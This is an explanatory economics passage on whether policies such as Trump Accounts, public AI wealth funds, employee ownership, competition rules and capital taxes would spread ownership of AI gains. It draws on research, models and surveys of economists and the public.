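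## What would spread ownership more widely?

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would raise many families' incomes but make few of them wealthy. Some would reduce the number of wealthy households, because the money has to come from people who already own a lot. Whether a proposal would put more households above $5 million is a separate question from whether it would change who receives the income from AI.

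Income can be spread more widely without spreading ownership much. A payment of $1,000 a month to every adult would change who gets the income, but most people would need the money to live on. Even an adult who invested every payment at 5% a year would have only about $600,000 after 25 years.

### Shares for every child

On July 4, 2026, the US government launched Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Parents had opened about 10 million by October 1, when the government created accounts for the other 60 million eligible children, according to *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* (Greene, 2026). Every American child with a Social Security number now has one.

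The Treasury deposits a one-time $1,000 for each US citizen born between 2025 and 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, according to the government's website, *The American Dream Starts Now*. Employers can contribute up to $2,500 a year tax-free, under rules that the IRS (2026), the US tax authority, proposed in August. The money must go into a fund that tracks a share index such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies. Proposed rules described in CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Issues Proposed Regs on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* would cap the fund's fees at 0.1% a year. Families can withdraw almost nothing until the year the child turns 18, when it becomes an ordinary retirement account, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Bessent*. After that, most withdrawals before the age of 59½ carry a 10% penalty as well as income tax, with exceptions such as college fees.

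American shares have returned about 10% a year over the long run, or about 7% after inflation. The table shows what an account would be worth at each rate, before tax.

| Paid in | Value at 18, growing 7% a year | Value at 18, growing 10% a year | Value at 60, growing 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at birth | $3,400 | $5,600 | $58,000 |
| $1,000 at birth, then $5,000 a year to 18 | $173,000 | $234,000 | $3.0 million |

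The $1,000 federal deposit alone would not make anyone wealthy, since it would have to grow by about 15% a year to reach $5 million by the age of 60. The accounts could create some wealthy households, but mostly among children whose parents can spare $5,000 a year.

Many families have not claimed even the $1,000. Automatic enrolment doesn't include it, so parents must apply separately (Stoddard 2026, *How to claim your child's Trump Account*). Greene reports that federal deposits came to $1.3 billion by early October, enough for 1.3 million children. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, and those born since January 2025 are eligible, so about a fifth of eligible children had received the money.

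Trump Accounts barely change who owns American companies. They held more than $9 billion by December 1, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026), or about $1 of every $19,000 in household wealth. Much of the money has come from donors. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children. Giving all 70 million children a combined 1% of household wealth would take $1.7 trillion, or about $25,000 each.

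Trammell and Patel suggest paying for something on that scale by taxing large inheritances and using the money to top up small ones, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for everyone. About half of what people leave behind is money they had saved for years they didn't live to see, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living.

### Public funds that own AI companies

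Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although more people worked part-time. Norway's much larger oil fund holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government spends about 3% of the fund each year through its budget instead of sending residents cheques.

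Neither fund makes anyone wealthy by the definition used here, because residents can't sell their share. But both funds pass income from capital to people who own none.

Politicians now want to do the same with AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). His bill would tax the companies to create a public fund that would pay dividends and spend money on housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). President Trump also says he wants the public to get a cut of the AI boom, though *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) describes only a handful of competing ideas in Washington. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

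AI companies have encouraged the idea of national funds that own stakes in AI. In October 2025 Anthropic listed such funds among the policies that governments might consider if AI displaced workers quickly. Ethan Zuckerman suspects that the companies' motives are partly defensive. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

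Sanders puts his fund at $7 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, each American household would receive about $2,100. That would matter to a family earning the median income of around $80,000, but it wouldn't make them wealthy. Existing owners would lose the $7 trillion. If Americans owned all of those shares and every fortune fell by the same percentage, household wealth would drop by 4%. The Pareto formula implies that about 120,000 fewer households would then have more than $10 million.

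The dividends would also take time to arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI still lose money, so a fund that held only their shares would at first have to sell some to pay anything out. The blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Norway invests its oil revenue in thousands of companies, which spreads its risk, while an AI fund would tie the public's money to a few firms in one volatile industry. The government would also regulate companies whose share prices it wanted to rise.

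A government could buy the shares instead of taking them, but that would transfer much less wealth to the public. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 5% and the shares returned 7%, it would earn $20 billion a year after interest, or about $150 per household. Share prices already include the AI profits that investors expect, so the public would gain a lot only if AI turned out to be much more profitable than that. The fund would mainly be insurance against that outcome.

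### Shares for workers and small savers

About 15 million Americans take part in employee stock ownership plans. In a typical sale to such a plan, a trust borrows money to buy the owner's shares, the company repays the loan from its profits, and workers receive the shares in their accounts over several years. They sell the shares back when they leave or retire.

This suits the owners of ordinary firms who want to retire, but it divides each fortune into small shares. Suppose a regional business earns $1.6 million a year and has 100 employees. At eight times profit, it is worth $12.8 million, or $128,000 per worker. If three-quarters of the profit depends on the owner, as Smith and colleagues' research suggests, only $32,000 per worker would remain after she leaves. Employee ownership makes people wealthy when a company is worth millions of dollars per worker, as Anthropic is. Such companies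 employ few people, which is partly why each share is so large.

Automation is a further problem because workers who lose their jobs stop earning shares. If a factory replaced 80 of its 100 workers with robots, most of its future profits would go to the other 20.

Small savers could also gain from being able to invest earlier in companies like Anthropic. Most private share sales in the United States are open only to people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, which might require stronger deposit insurance. They also suggest using regulation or tax to make it easier for fast-growing companies to go public, or harder for them to stay private.

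Access alone wouldn't help people who own no shares. If everyone else invested in proportion to the listed shares they already own, the top tenth of households would get about 93% of the gains, based on Trammell and Patel's ownership figures for 2023. These investments could still push some families with $3 million or $4 million past the $5 million line.

Fees could wipe out even that benefit. If private companies returned 10% a year and listed ones 7%, a private fund charging a traditional fee of 2% a year plus a fifth of the profits would leave savers with about 6.4%, less than they would earn in a cheap index fund. Earlier listings would avoid these fees because index funds could buy the shares directly.

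### Competition spreads benefits, not fortunes

Competition regulators can block mergers between AI developers, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, so that rivals keep pushing prices down. This shifts some of AI's gains from shareholders to customers, but it may reduce the number of wealthy households because company shares are worth less.

More competition would reduce the wealth of many Main Street millionaires. If states let carmakers sell directly to the public, buyers would probably pay less and some car dealers' wealth would fall below $5 million. But competition can also create new owners by letting a start-up buy the AI tools that its larger rivals use.

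Trammell and Patel describe a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few companies, or even one. Anyone could buy shares, and governments would regulate the companies like utilities. Far more people could then own part of frontier AI, but customers would depend on the regulator to keep prices down.

### Would taxing capital help workers?

Trammell and Patel think that once machines can do all the work, only redistribution on a much larger scale could stop inequality from growing without limit. They propose a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. Since nearly all income would come from capital, wage taxes would raise almost nothing. Taxes on land and other natural resources wouldn't be enough either, because those resources earn only about 5% of income.

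The tax would have to be global, because investors can move their money. If owners put all their new investment in a low-tax country, they would have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Countries have cooperated on taxes before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But under full automation, a tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

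Albrecht replies that even a perfectly enforced global tax would hurt workers as long as they still earn wages. Savers can avoid the tax by saving less, which leaves less money to invest in machines. With fewer machines, each worker produces and earns less.

We can test his argument in the example economy, where machines replace workers fairly easily (s is 2) and lose 5% of their value each year, and their owners want a 3% return. Owners stop adding machines once the last one earns 8% of its price a year. Suppose the government taxes returns, after wear and tear, at 25% and gives workers all the money. A machine must then earn 9% to leave owners with 3%, and fewer machines can earn that much.

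| | Machines | Wages | Tax money paid to workers | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Just after the tax | 100 | 100 | 19 | 119 |
| After owners have adjusted | 53 | 82 | 13 | 95 |

Workers gain at first but end up 5% worse off, even though they receive all the tax revenue. Albrecht adds that the loss is larger when machines and workers are easy to substitute for each other, because firms then cut back more on machines when machines become more expensive. Trammell and Patel's inequality argument depends on the same easy substitution, and on capital growing quickly whenever returns are good.

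The result changes if AI makes the whole economy twice as productive, because each machine then always earns at least 10.7%, or 5.7% after wear and tear. A 25% tax leaves owners with about 4.3%, still more than they need to keep building. Payments from the tax eventually matter far more than wages to a family without shares. Under the textbook rule, with c set to 1, the tax would cut long-run growth from about 2.7% to 1.3% a year. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does now.

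Albrecht is therefore right if people's work remains important and savers cut back when returns fall. Trammell and Patel are right if wages have become a negligible part of income. Albrecht thinks the economy would spend decades in the first situation even if it were heading for the second.

His result depends on how strongly savers respond. Moll and colleagues think attracting more capital requires a permanently higher return. If so, capital owners would bear part of the tax. Some AI profits are also much larger than investors need to justify investing. A tax on that excess would discourage less investment in machines than a tax on all capital income, although it could discourage the research that leads to such profits.

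A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would avoid much of the damage to saving. Trammell has since added a note to the essay accepting this, but he points out that the tax would leave ownership as concentrated as before.

### Which policies would outlast human work?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a single model. In the model, production needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other, and whichever is scarcer earns most of the income.

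If AI is only a tool, or can do some essential tasks but not others, human work stays scarce and people keep earning a large share of income. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes abundant, so computers and robots become the scarce input and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. AI software's share may rise sharply for a while, but in the long run it falls towards zero in all these cases.

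The researchers measure inequality by how widely incomes vary around the average. Under full automation with a capital tax at rate t, the long-run result for human owners in a closed economy is

variance of income = (1 − t)² × variance of capital income,

where each person's income is measured relative to the average and the government shares the tax money equally. A 50% tax cuts the variance to a quarter, which halves the typical gap from the average.

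| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income, some tasks automated | Inequality of income, all tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes in capital for everyone | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, computers or robots, shared equally | Unchanged | Lower | Lower |
| Auctioned permits to build computers and robots, shared equally | Unchanged | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land, shared equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower |
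| Tax on consumption, shared equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use, shared equally | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

These are long-run results. A tax on AI use could reduce inequality at first, because so few people own AI companies, but the effect would fade as the software's share of income shrank.

Giving everyone a stake in capital, or "universal basic capital", is the only policy in the table that changes who owns it. The stakes would grow with the economy automatically, whereas politicians would have to keep raising a cash payment for it to keep up. People would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Trump Accounts don't meet that condition, because their owners can cash them in as adults.

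The model has no numbers. It assumes that households will save enough to keep the economy growing, so it can't settle the argument with Albrecht about whether they would. The researchers also assume that people remain in control of advanced AI, since otherwise redistribution might be irrelevant.

Suppose a public fund took a quarter of every American household's wealth and gave each household an equal stake in the fund, worth about $316,000. By a rough calculation, the median household's wealth, including its stake, would rise from $216,000 to about $478,000, and the number of households with more than $10 million would fall by about a third.

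Rapid growth could more than make up for that loss. If wealth then grew by 10% a year for a decade, about three times as many households as today would have more than $10 million, compared with 4.2 times as many without the fund. This assumes that taking a quarter of every fortune wouldn't slow growth, which is optimistic.

### What economists and the public favour

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, led by Karger, covered six policies, none of which would give people shares. Economists preferred help for people who lose their jobs.

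| Policy | How it would work | Economists in favour | Economists against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years, from a payroll tax | 71.8% | 19.9% |
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of old pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | not stated |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | About $120 billion a year for research and infrastructure | 55.8% | not stated |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% sales tax (VAT) | 37.4% | 38.2% |
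| Tax on computing | $50 per megawatt-hour for heavy AI users, paid out as cheques | not stated | 45.9% |
| Job guarantee | A federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 56.8% |

The public also liked retraining but was much keener on broad programmes. A job guarantee had 57.1% support and a basic income 47.9%. Economists thought a basic income would lower the share of adults in the workforce by two percentage points by 2030 and have no effect on growth. If AI progress is rapid, they expected retraining to add 0.2 points to annual growth, though several doubted that workers could retrain quickly enough.

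Respondents judged the policies without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, so their preferences are weak evidence of what they would want if jobs were scarce. Some wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly.

Americans seem open to public ownership. In one survey, 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (covered in Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Some of these supporters already own a little of that stock through their retirement accounts.
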